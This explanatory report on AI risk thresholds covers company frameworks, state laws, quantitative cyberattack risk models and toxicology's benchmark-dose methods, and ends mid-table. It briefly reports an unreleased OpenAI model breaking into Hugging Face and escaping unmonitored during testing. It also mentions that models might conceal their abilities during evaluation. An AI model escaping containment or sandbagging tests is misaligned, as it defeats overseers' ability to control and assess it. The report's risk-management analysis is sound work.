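# Setting risk thresholds for autonomous AI agents from observed harm rather than theory

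## Risk thresholds and the point where harm begins

An autonomous AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to software tools, that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses those steps itself. A person sets the task and may check the work occasionally, but does not approve every action. An agent that repairs faults in a company's software might read files, run commands, send messages and alter a live database, for minutes or for days. The longer it runs and the more it can access, the more damage it can do if it makes a mistake or if someone uses it to commit crimes.

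The companies that build autonomous AI agents, and the legislators who regulate them, divide risk into levels and attach duties to each. Above a given threshold, a developer must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model. Most thresholds are based on argument and expert judgement about which abilities could lead to a catastrophe. The alternative is to find the level at which harm begins to appear in practice and set the threshold some distance below it. Evidence for that level could come from controlled tests, accidents during testing and records of agents in use. This evidence is hard to use because serious harm is rare and often discovered late.

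### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and risk regimes

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries, such as US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit specifies an event, a probability and a unit of exposure, so an engineer can check an aircraft against it.

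A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards and is used in place of a risk threshold. For example, OpenAI has a capability threshold for models that can automate an entire cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended target. This threshold does not include a probability of harm. A model with that ability could do great damage if anyone can download it, but very little if a few vetted engineers use it under supervision.

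A risk regime is the range between two thresholds in which one set of rules applies. For example, OpenAI's High and Critical cyber levels are the thresholds of one regime. A model that has reached High but not Critical needs one set of safeguards, and a model at Critical needs a stronger set.

Companies care about risk but work with abilities, largely because risk is hard to measure. Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds the more principled tool, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine release decisions. They recommend that a company first state how much risk it will accept, then use a risk model (a map of the pathways from a hazard to harm) to find the ability at which risk would pass that limit, and use that ability as the working trigger. Even so, they want the risk threshold only to inform the choice of trigger, not to settle it. The whole procedure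 depends on the middle step, which links ability to harm, and observed harm could replace an estimate there.

Some rules use the amount of computation spent on training as an even rougher proxy for risk. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations pose "systemic risk". Training compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk, so Koessler and her co-authors would use it only to select models for closer examination.

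### Damage onset

Damage onset is the lowest level of an exposure variable at which harm occurs above background at a stated rate. The exposure variable is the quantity that rises until harm appears, such as the model's capability, its autonomy, its access to accounts and tools, or the time it works without human checks. Background is the harm that would have happened anyway. Onset is a fact about agents and their surroundings, which investigators can estimate well or badly, whereas a threshold is a decision. Even a regulator who knew the onset exactly would still have to decide how far below it to set the threshold.

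Estimating the point where harm begins requires choosing an exposure variable, a definition of harm, and the rate of harm that counts as the beginning. Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its servers and lets it work for longer and longer periods without a human check. For each period length, the company records a thousand runs of that length and compares them with a thousand runs of the same jobs in which an engineer approved every step. The figures below are fictional.

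| Time without a human check | Runs with any change outside the task | Runs with a loss above $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (every step approved) | 2 | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 30 | 1 |
| 72 hours | 90 | 6 |

The point where harm begins depends on what counts as harm and how far its rate must rise above background. If harm means any change outside the task, and the threshold is one run per thousand above background, the onset is one hour. If only losses above $10,000 count, the onset at the same threshold is eight hours, but that figure rests on a single event that may have been bad luck. Raising the threshold to one run in a hundred above background moves the onset for changes outside the task to eight hours, and the large losses don't reach that threshold within three days.

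The choice of exposure variable matters as much. The danger may depend on the number of unreviewed actions, even though time is a natural choice for this agent. If next year's model takes ten times as many actions per hour, an eight-hour limit would allow it as many unreviewed actions as the old model took in eighty hours.

The rate of large losses also depends on whether the company counts them per run or per hour. When runs lengthened from eight hours to 72, large losses rose sixfold, from one to six per thousand runs. But the hourly rate fell by a third, from one per 8,000 hours of work to one per 12,000. The unit the company reports therefore affects whether longer periods without checks appear to have made the agent more dangerous or only given it more time to fail.

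### The thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

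OpenAI based its decision to rate a model Critical on evaluations, not on any record of harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported in August 2026 that, after preliminary evaluations, the company could not rule out that level for its forthcoming model, Astra. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. A different, unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Real harm to an outsider therefore began with a model that OpenAI had not rated Critical. This does not make the threshold wrong, since it is meant to prevent harm far worse than one break-in.

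In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because of the break-in and Astra's test results. It also made a new form of monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as its Sol model. This monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated that model. Of the three companies' thresholds, the new monitoring threshold comes closest to having been changed in response to observed harm, but it is based on one event and not on a rate of harm.

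OpenAI published two further statements in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* sorts safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also offers a starting point for shared safety standards, but this is only a proposal.

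Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), covers a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what an attacker could get without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues class this threshold as outcome-based and OpenAI's as capability-based, and they point out that one model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's. But neither "sufficient" nor "severe" corresponds to a number of victims or a sum of money, so Google DeepMind can't have set the threshold from a tally of past attacks, and counting future attacks couldn't show that a model had crossed it.

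Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy described the worrying abilities but left the exact threshold open as not yet clear, and version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category. The company still runs cyber evaluations, but no result commits it to new safeguards. Two revisions followed in April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, and version 3.2 lets the trust that helps oversee the company request outside review of those reports. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that version 3 also abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

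Anthropic has a threshold for AI research itself, which is met when AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended share prospectus of November 10, 2026, in which the company declared this threshold met. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

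This is close to the opposite of waiting for an observed onset, but Anthropic had a reason for it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company admitted in an earlier version of the prospectus that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* describes a similar lesson from the policy's first two years, when uncertainty grew about when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A company that expects to notice late has good grounds to act on a forecast, though outsiders then have little to check the decision against.

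### Catastrophic risk in California and New York law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a definition of catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues summarise it as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the damage must be property damage from a single incident, so ten separate incidents of $200 million each would not meet the definition, even though they total $2 billion.

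The definition sets how severe an outcome must be but gives no numerical probability, so it is only half of a risk threshold. Companies that publish severity figures have chosen different ones. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That dollar amount is at least a hundred times the statutory one.

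Observed harm cannot settle which of these figures is right. Records might show how often agents with a given degree of autonomy cause losses of a given size, but whether fifty injured people are too many is a question of values. Koessler and her co-authors say that setting any such number involves weighing harm against benefit, considering the cost of precautions, and deciding how to treat uncertainty about both. They therefore regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set it. The statutory figure does rule out waiting for a catastrophe to learn where catastrophe begins. Anyone who wants to base a threshold on evidence must count smaller harms and argue that they predict larger ones.

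### How far company frameworks quantify risk

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk the company will accept, with 22%, ahead of OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

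None of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or described a process for setting its tolerance. If any company did consult evidence of observed harm, its framework does not describe how. Most of the thresholds that trigger safeguards were also expressed in words rather than numbers, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and no indication of how much uplift is meaningful. Eight companies scored 10% or less for quantitative triggers. No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users bypass a model's refusals.

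OpenAI's trigger for AI self-improvement is one of the few that are numerical. It is a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company can compare that with its own records, but the trigger measures the speed of research, and a model can reach it without anyone being harmed.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments rather than conduct, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped to write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies they assessed, and their assessment predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Still, their finding that no company gives a probability for the harm it will accept does not depend on small differences in scoring. Anterola and colleagues reached a compatible view in 2026, calling company thresholds ad hoc and thinly justified.

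### Deriving thresholds and fitting them

Thresholds derived from theory can be set before anyone is hurt. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call for policies that prevent intolerable outcomes from ever occurring, and would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety than wait for better data. Aviation and nuclear power improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that AI may not allow this because some harms could be irreversible or global, abilities may jump before safeguards exist, and a model might conceal its abilities during testing. The weakness of the theoretical approach is its imprecision. Raman and colleagues concede that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range when a regulator wants a specific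 threshold.

Fitting thresholds to observed harm lets other people check and correct them. A threshold is too high if agents below it cause harm at more than the stated rate, and too low if agents far above it cause none over a great many runs. Wording such as "sufficient uplift" can't be tested this way, and Anterola and colleagues complain that outsiders often cannot verify that a threshold has been crossed because companies rely on private tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast, which makes it more important that thresholds can be corrected. People who build thresholds from theory want observations too. Anterola and colleagues call the numbers in their own cyber model illustrative, and would replace them with structured expert estimates, incident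 histories, results from simulated attacks and audited measurements of safeguards. The drawback of fitting a threshold to observations is that some harm must have occurred, and somebody must have recorded both the harm and the number of runs in which it might have occurred.

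## Thresholds derived from risk models

A risk model allows a company or regulator to set a threshold for a harm that has never happened. The modeller breaks a catastrophe into steps, estimates each step from whatever evidence exists, and combines the estimates. Risk models matter most for events far outside the historical record. In a July 2026 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Matthew van der Merwe asks whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to count as catastrophic. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid, so past grid attacks alone are of very little help in setting a threshold.

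A risk model can also show which AI ability to watch for. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (John Halstead and Luca Righetti, 2026) uses historical cases and a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters to study worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. The main obstacle it identifies is developing exploits that need no user action, give an attacker extensive remote control, and work against widely used software. A developer could test its AI models for that ability without waiting for the first AI-built worm.

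### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. One is that a company can hold cyber risk and biological risk to the same standard if it limits both in the same unit, such as expected deaths per year. If experts instead write a separate threshold for each ability, they may accept far more danger in one field than in another without realising it. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to loosen its standard after seeing a risk estimate.

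Risk models also account for how likely harm is. In 2024, Koessler and her co-authors observed that companies seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how probable that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or defenses may have improved.

In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those thresholds, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Other industries have set very different limits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, official limits range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion.

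Apart from being unreliable, the estimates can be biased, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to make them low. Koessler and her co-authors suggest having a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to lower the overall estimate. Although their approach is theoretical, they also want companies to improve the estimates with data on near misses and small-scale harm.

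### The six steps of Murray and colleagues

Several AI companies already map how attackers might use their models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how to turn such a map into numbers:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a method. Their example categories for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so they keep the ones that are common in historical data or where AI would help most, and drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems.
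2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using historical rates, case studies and incident reports.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability. These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model of a given ability.
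6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible totals.

The fifth step estimates how a model's ability affects the risk of harm. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if a given coding task is the hardest that its AI model can reliably solve. The expert does this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to probability. Experts answer alone at first, then discuss their answers and revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. A company can then use the curves to find the benchmark score at which total risk passes its limit, and make that score its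 capability threshold.

If a numerical model predicts that damage will rise tenfold but yearly estimates of damage don't change, its builders know they have to review the model.

However, the curves consist of expert judgement. Murray and colleagues used benchmarks instead of incident reports because reports involving AI were too scarce for robust statistics and might not describe newer models. They acknowledge that the shortage of data on actual harm makes their models hard to validate. In one small check of the baseline estimates, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he read the estimates carefully and could spot bad ones, but the check covered only one reviewer and three false estimates.

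Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They convened a panel of human experts for only one of the nine, and experimented with using language models in place of human experts to produce estimates at scale.

### Estimates of global cybercrime losses

A cyber risk model needs an estimate of the harm that criminals already cause. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) argues that judging whether a threshold should be a 10% rise in cybercrime, a doubling or something else requires knowing how large cybercrime is today. It estimates current damages at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, a 10% rise would add between $10 billion and $100 billion a year.

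In GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, Lukosiute and her co-authors surveyed 27 earlier estimates and combined three sources: a survey of British business victims and a survey of individual American victims, both scaled up to the whole world, and global spending on cybersecurity. Their total includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. They report that the estimate received extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

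Counting defence spending can change the answer a great deal. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) cites a 2013 study by Anderson and colleagues, who found that people spent about ten times as much on preventing typical online fraud as they lost directly to it.

Reported losses are much smaller than the estimated total. In 2024, the FBI received 859,532 complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses. Many victims never complain, and in the most serious cases they never notice the crime. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), a study of French victim records, calls this an iceberg effect. Even the income of a single criminal operation is hard to measure. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) put the revenue of the DeadBolt ransomware at $2.47 million, 39 times the figure obtained from two popular internet scanning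 services.

### The expected-harm model for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues built a cyber model on the $500 billion baseline and the method of Murray and colleagues. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over ten types of attack.

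For ransomware against large companies, for example, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year. Half of them succeed, at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. Anterola and her co-authors assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 10% more attempts. They assume that 60% of these 5,000 extra attempts would succeed, which adds $12 billion. They leave the success rate of existing attackers unchanged. If that rate also rose from 50% to 60%, this row would add $32 billion.

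The table groups the ten types of attack into five.

| Type of attack | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.40 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses, and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws or suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
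| Attacks on critical infrastructure and national targets | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

The first two rows, both low-skill, high-volume crime, account for $49.65 billion of the added harm, or 73%. The more skilled attacks that company thresholds mainly describe add much less.

When an attack has several stages, P is a product. An attacker on a large company has to get in, run code, gain higher privileges, move through the network, collect data, take it out and profit from it. The probability of each stage assumes that all the earlier stages have succeeded, so the probability of the whole attack is:

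0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

The probabilities of alternative routes combine differently. An attacker who can get in through either phishing or a software flaw fails only if both routes fail. If phishing worked 40% of the time and the software flaw 30%, the chance of getting in would be 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58%.

Breaking the attack into stages shows where AI would help an attacker most and where a defence would do the most good. But the $67.9 billion total does not use the 8.4% success probability from this chain. For attacks on large companies, it uses 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs. The two estimates of the same probability differ sevenfold, which the paper calls an open modelling question. This may be partly because the stage probabilities come from Barrett and colleagues' work on ransomware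 against small firms, while the simulation tested the takeover of a corporate network. With 8.4% in place of 60%, attacks on large companies would add about $2.5 billion to the total instead of $18 billion.

### Measured inputs and the authors' own priors

Only two inputs to the $67.9 billion figure have an outside source: the $500 billion baseline, itself a rough estimate, and the six completed attacks in ten runs. The rest are priors, here meaning values the authors chose by judgement to illustrate the method. They include the number of extra attempts, the other success rates, and the division of the baseline among the ten types of attack. Anterola and colleagues warn against using the values for release decisions.

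The values in the ten baseline rows were chosen to add up to $500 billion, so their agreement with that total is no evidence that any row is right. Phishing contributes $80 billion, based on 80 million attempts with a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per successful attempt. With the same success rate, 8 million attempts and a loss of $100,000 per successful attempt would also give $80 billion.

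The added harm also depends on how the baseline is divided among the rows. Suppose the $40 billion for common malware belonged instead to attacks through unknown software flaws. The baseline would still be $500 billion, but the added harm would fall to about $60.8 billion, because the assumed help from AI is much smaller for those attacks. An independent check would be to estimate each row from its own records, such as insurance claims or ransom payments, and compare the sum with $500 billion.

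The uncertainty in the baseline also makes the model's prediction hard to test. An extra $67.9 billion would be a rise of about 14%, but the interval around the baseline is $900 billion wide. A survey repeated every year with the same method might still detect such a rise, since many of its errors would recur, but a comparison between estimates made by different methods could not.

### How a model's release changes the total

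The same model can do more harm if more people can use it freely. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers and 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. For access limited to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most skilled, who can more easily pose as legitimate customers.

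Each multiplier depends on how many attackers gain access, how much of the model's ability remains available to them, how heavily they can use it, and how often monitoring misses them, with an allowance for leaks. None of the values was measured on real safeguards. The table shows the added harm per year for three baseline sizes.

| Form of release | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
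|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

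The paper makes only one strong claim, that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds across the whole interval for the baseline. The risk model leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders, but even if defenders cancelled all the added low-skill crime, $18.25 billion of the added harm would remain.

However, these checks change one assumption at a time. Combining a $100 billion baseline, a complete defence against the added low-skill crime and the 8.4% success rate would reduce the added harm to about $0.55 billion. That combination may be unlikely, but the result is less secure than the separate checks suggest.

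The result for vetted customers is weaker because it depends on the multipliers. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. The paper offers this as a target for auditors to check and does not claim that any existing safeguards achieve it.

The surviving result supports restrictions on release, but it does not show at what level of ability they should start. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the total is still $49.9 billion, almost fifty times a $1 billion limit. The total stays this high because the authors remove only the attacks on large companies and leave the low-skill estimates unchanged. They place their proposed trigger at the first completion of a full simulated attack, and say this choice does not depend on the dollar figures. Their cyber threshold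 therefore comes from an observed change in test results rather than from the model of harm they built.

### Annual totals and single incidents

The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which counts property damage from a single incident, whereas the model adds up a year of harm from many incidents. Phishing adds $19.2 billion through 1.92 million successful attacks of $10,000 each, far below the legal threshold. The two totals also cover different things, since the $500 billion baseline includes spending on defence.

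Only two of the ten types of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise of national-scale targets, cost more than $1 billion per success on average. Together they add about $10 million a year in expected harm, and the paper's inputs imply roughly one extra success every 380 years. Billion-dollar incidents would be more frequent than that because types of attack with lower averages can also include them. Attacks through suppliers, for example, cost $500 million on average and would add about one success every three years, some of which could exceed $1 billion.

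Anterola and colleagues recognise the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. A regulator who wanted to limit total annual harm would need to justify the size of that limit separately, and one concerned with single catastrophes would need a model of how harm varies between incidents.

### Why there is no number for biological risk

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they do not give a threshold. A cyber model can draw on at least some real events, through records of breaches and software flaws. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never succeeded in modern times, so N is effectively zero, nobody has observed the probability of completing every stage, and h is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each quantity, but there is no set of past attacks to check their estimates against. Murray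 and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, although that limit applies to the past and not to what future models might make possible.

Tests of AI models do not reliably show how much the models would help an attacker. Models do well on tests of knowledge, and the best models score about 52% on a virology test on which experts average about 22%. But an attack also requires materials and practical laboratory skill, and trials that cover most of the process show smaller and less consistent effects. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. A 2024 experiment at RAND, a research organisation, found no significant difference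 between attack plans made with language models and plans made with the internet alone.

Better planning might matter little. Suppose planning succeeds half the time, and all the later stages together succeed once in 10,000 attempts. An AI model that made planning certain to succeed would double the overall probability, but only from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. For this reason, the future threshold the authors sketch would count improvements at the physical and practical stages. It might trigger when the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in the probability of success exceeds a preset level, such as a doubling. Nobody has yet collected the expert estimates this would require. The authors also warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are already weakening the physical and practical barriers.

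A risk model can reasonably lack a numerical estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also accepts that such estimates are not always feasible or appropriate, partly because the science of measuring AI is underdeveloped.

### A rate-of-progress threshold for AI research

Automated AI research could make many other dangers worse by speeding up AI development. Because it has no single path to harm and no historical precedent, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on a change in the rate of AI progress rather than a model of the harm. The threshold is met when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months.

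They took these numbers from the companies' existing thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace, which they treat as lasting a year, so it gives twelve extra months of progress. OpenAI's is five times the usual pace for "several months". If that means three months, it gives fifteen months of progress in three, also twelve extra. They chose OpenAI's version as the common minimum because it requires more advanced abilities. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions only substantial acceleration, so it is compatible with OpenAI's.

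The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The rate of progress is the difference between the scores of two leading models from the same company, divided by the time between their releases. The paper compares this rate with a trend from a fixed earlier period, because steady acceleration would also raise a trend that kept updating, and a break might never appear.

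They applied the calculation to Mythos Preview, using approximate scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, so progress had become about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. Over those 134 days, Anthropic gained about seven months of progress beyond the trend, compared with the twelve months the threshold requires.

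Outsiders can repeat this calculation, but it is much harder for them to check thresholds that depend on conditions inside a company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such threshold. A company reaches it when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers. Another threshold is met if agents could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. No company could observe either condition directly without running a drastic experiment. The paper describes its thresholds as tools for communication, not triggers for action.

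The rate-of-progress threshold relies on observation, but the data cannot show whether a fivefold acceleration is dangerous, or whether danger starts at twofold. The measurement also lags, because the progress that led to a new model happened before that model could help with research. A company could postpone a release to keep the measured rate down, so outside auditors might need access to unreleased models. The index also cannot show whether the acceleration came from AI or from the company buying more computing power. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress could justify extra safeguards in either case, because it would leave less time to prepare for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers.

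## How toxicology and robotics fit limits to observed injury

To find the dose at which harm begins, toxicologists give groups of animals increasing doses until some become ill, then derive a limit from the number that do. Robot engineers have similarly pressed and struck volunteers until it hurt. Both fields have had to work out what to do when the harm is too rare or too serious to measure directly.

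### The no-observed-adverse-effect level

In a typical toxicity study, investigators give groups of animals different doses of a chemical and give a control group none. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose at which the animals show no statistically significant harm compared with the control group. For many years, regulators used this dose as the starting point for limits on human exposure.

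A study can fail to show harm because it is too small. If an agent's true rate of harm were 13.9%, 20 runs in a row would still be harmless 5% of the time, because 0.861<sup>20</sup> is about 0.05. Twenty harmless runs are therefore compatible with any true rate up to 13.9%, using a one-sided 95% limit. With 200 harmless runs, the limit falls to 1.5%. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) uses a somewhat stricter interval and gives an upper limit of 49% for six animals that all stay healthy.

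A smaller study tends to produce a higher "safe" dose, so a manufacturer who wants a lenient limit has a reason to test few animals. The NOAEL also has to be one of the doses tested. If investigators test 10 and 100 milligrams and find harm only at 100, the NOAEL is 10, even if harm begins at 90.

The term "no-observed-adverse-effect level" (NOAEL) suggests a dose without effects, but the Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* reports that this is a prominent misconception. According to the EPA, simulations and reanalyses of animal studies show that the true rate of harm above background averages about 5–20% at the NOAEL. For harms that an animal either suffers or doesn't, the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) puts the average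 close to 10%.

### The benchmark dose

The statistician Kenny Crump proposed an alternative in 1984. Investigators choose a small increase in harm, called the benchmark response, and fit a curve to the results from all the dose groups. The dose at which the curve reaches that increase is the benchmark dose, which can lie between the doses they tested.

For harms that either happen or don't, toxicologists usually measure the increase as extra risk:

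extra risk at dose d = [P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)]

P(d) is the probability of harm at dose d, and P(0) is the background probability. Extra risk is the share of animals harmed by the dose among those that would otherwise have stayed healthy. If 2% of unexposed animals fall ill, 10% extra risk means that 11.8% of exposed animals do.

Regulators start from the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose rather than the best estimate. A small or noisy study has a wide confidence interval and therefore a low limit. This reverses the incentive the NOAEL creates, because a manufacturer who wants a higher limit has to collect better data.

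The benchmark response is still a choice. EPA asks investigators to always report the dose for 10% extra risk, because 10% is near the smallest effect that common animal studies can detect. But it does not make 10% the default for setting limits. It suggests that 5% or less may suit some severe effects, and more than 10% may suit early warning signs. Studies of human populations often use 1%. For agents, a 10% rate might be tolerable for badly named files but would not be for deleted databases.

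Where the test doses fall can matter more than how many animals are tested. In a simulation study of birth defects and low fetal weight that EPA describes, the most precise results came from designs in which two doses raised the rate of harm above background and one of them was near the benchmark response. With such a design, increasing the group size from 10 litters to 20 hardly improved the results. The worst results came from designs in which only one dose raised the rate, and raised it far above the benchmark response. Similarly, someone who tests agents only on very easy and very dangerous assignments would learn little about where harm begins.

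### A worked example with invented data

In this invented example, a company lets an agent work for one, two, four or eight hours between human checks, with 20 runs at each length. In another 20 control runs, an engineer approves every step and no harm occurs.

Two simple curves might describe the results. In the constant-hazard curve, P = 1 − exp(−bd), each hour carries the same risk however long the agent has been working. In the rising-hazard curve, P = 1 − exp(−bd²), the risk per hour grows with time, as it might if the agent's errors built on one another. In both, d is the number of hours between checks and b is the value that makes the observed results most probable, which is about 0.034 for constant hazard and 0.0062 for rising hazard.

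| Hours between checks | Harmful runs out of 20 | Expected with constant hazard | Expected with rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
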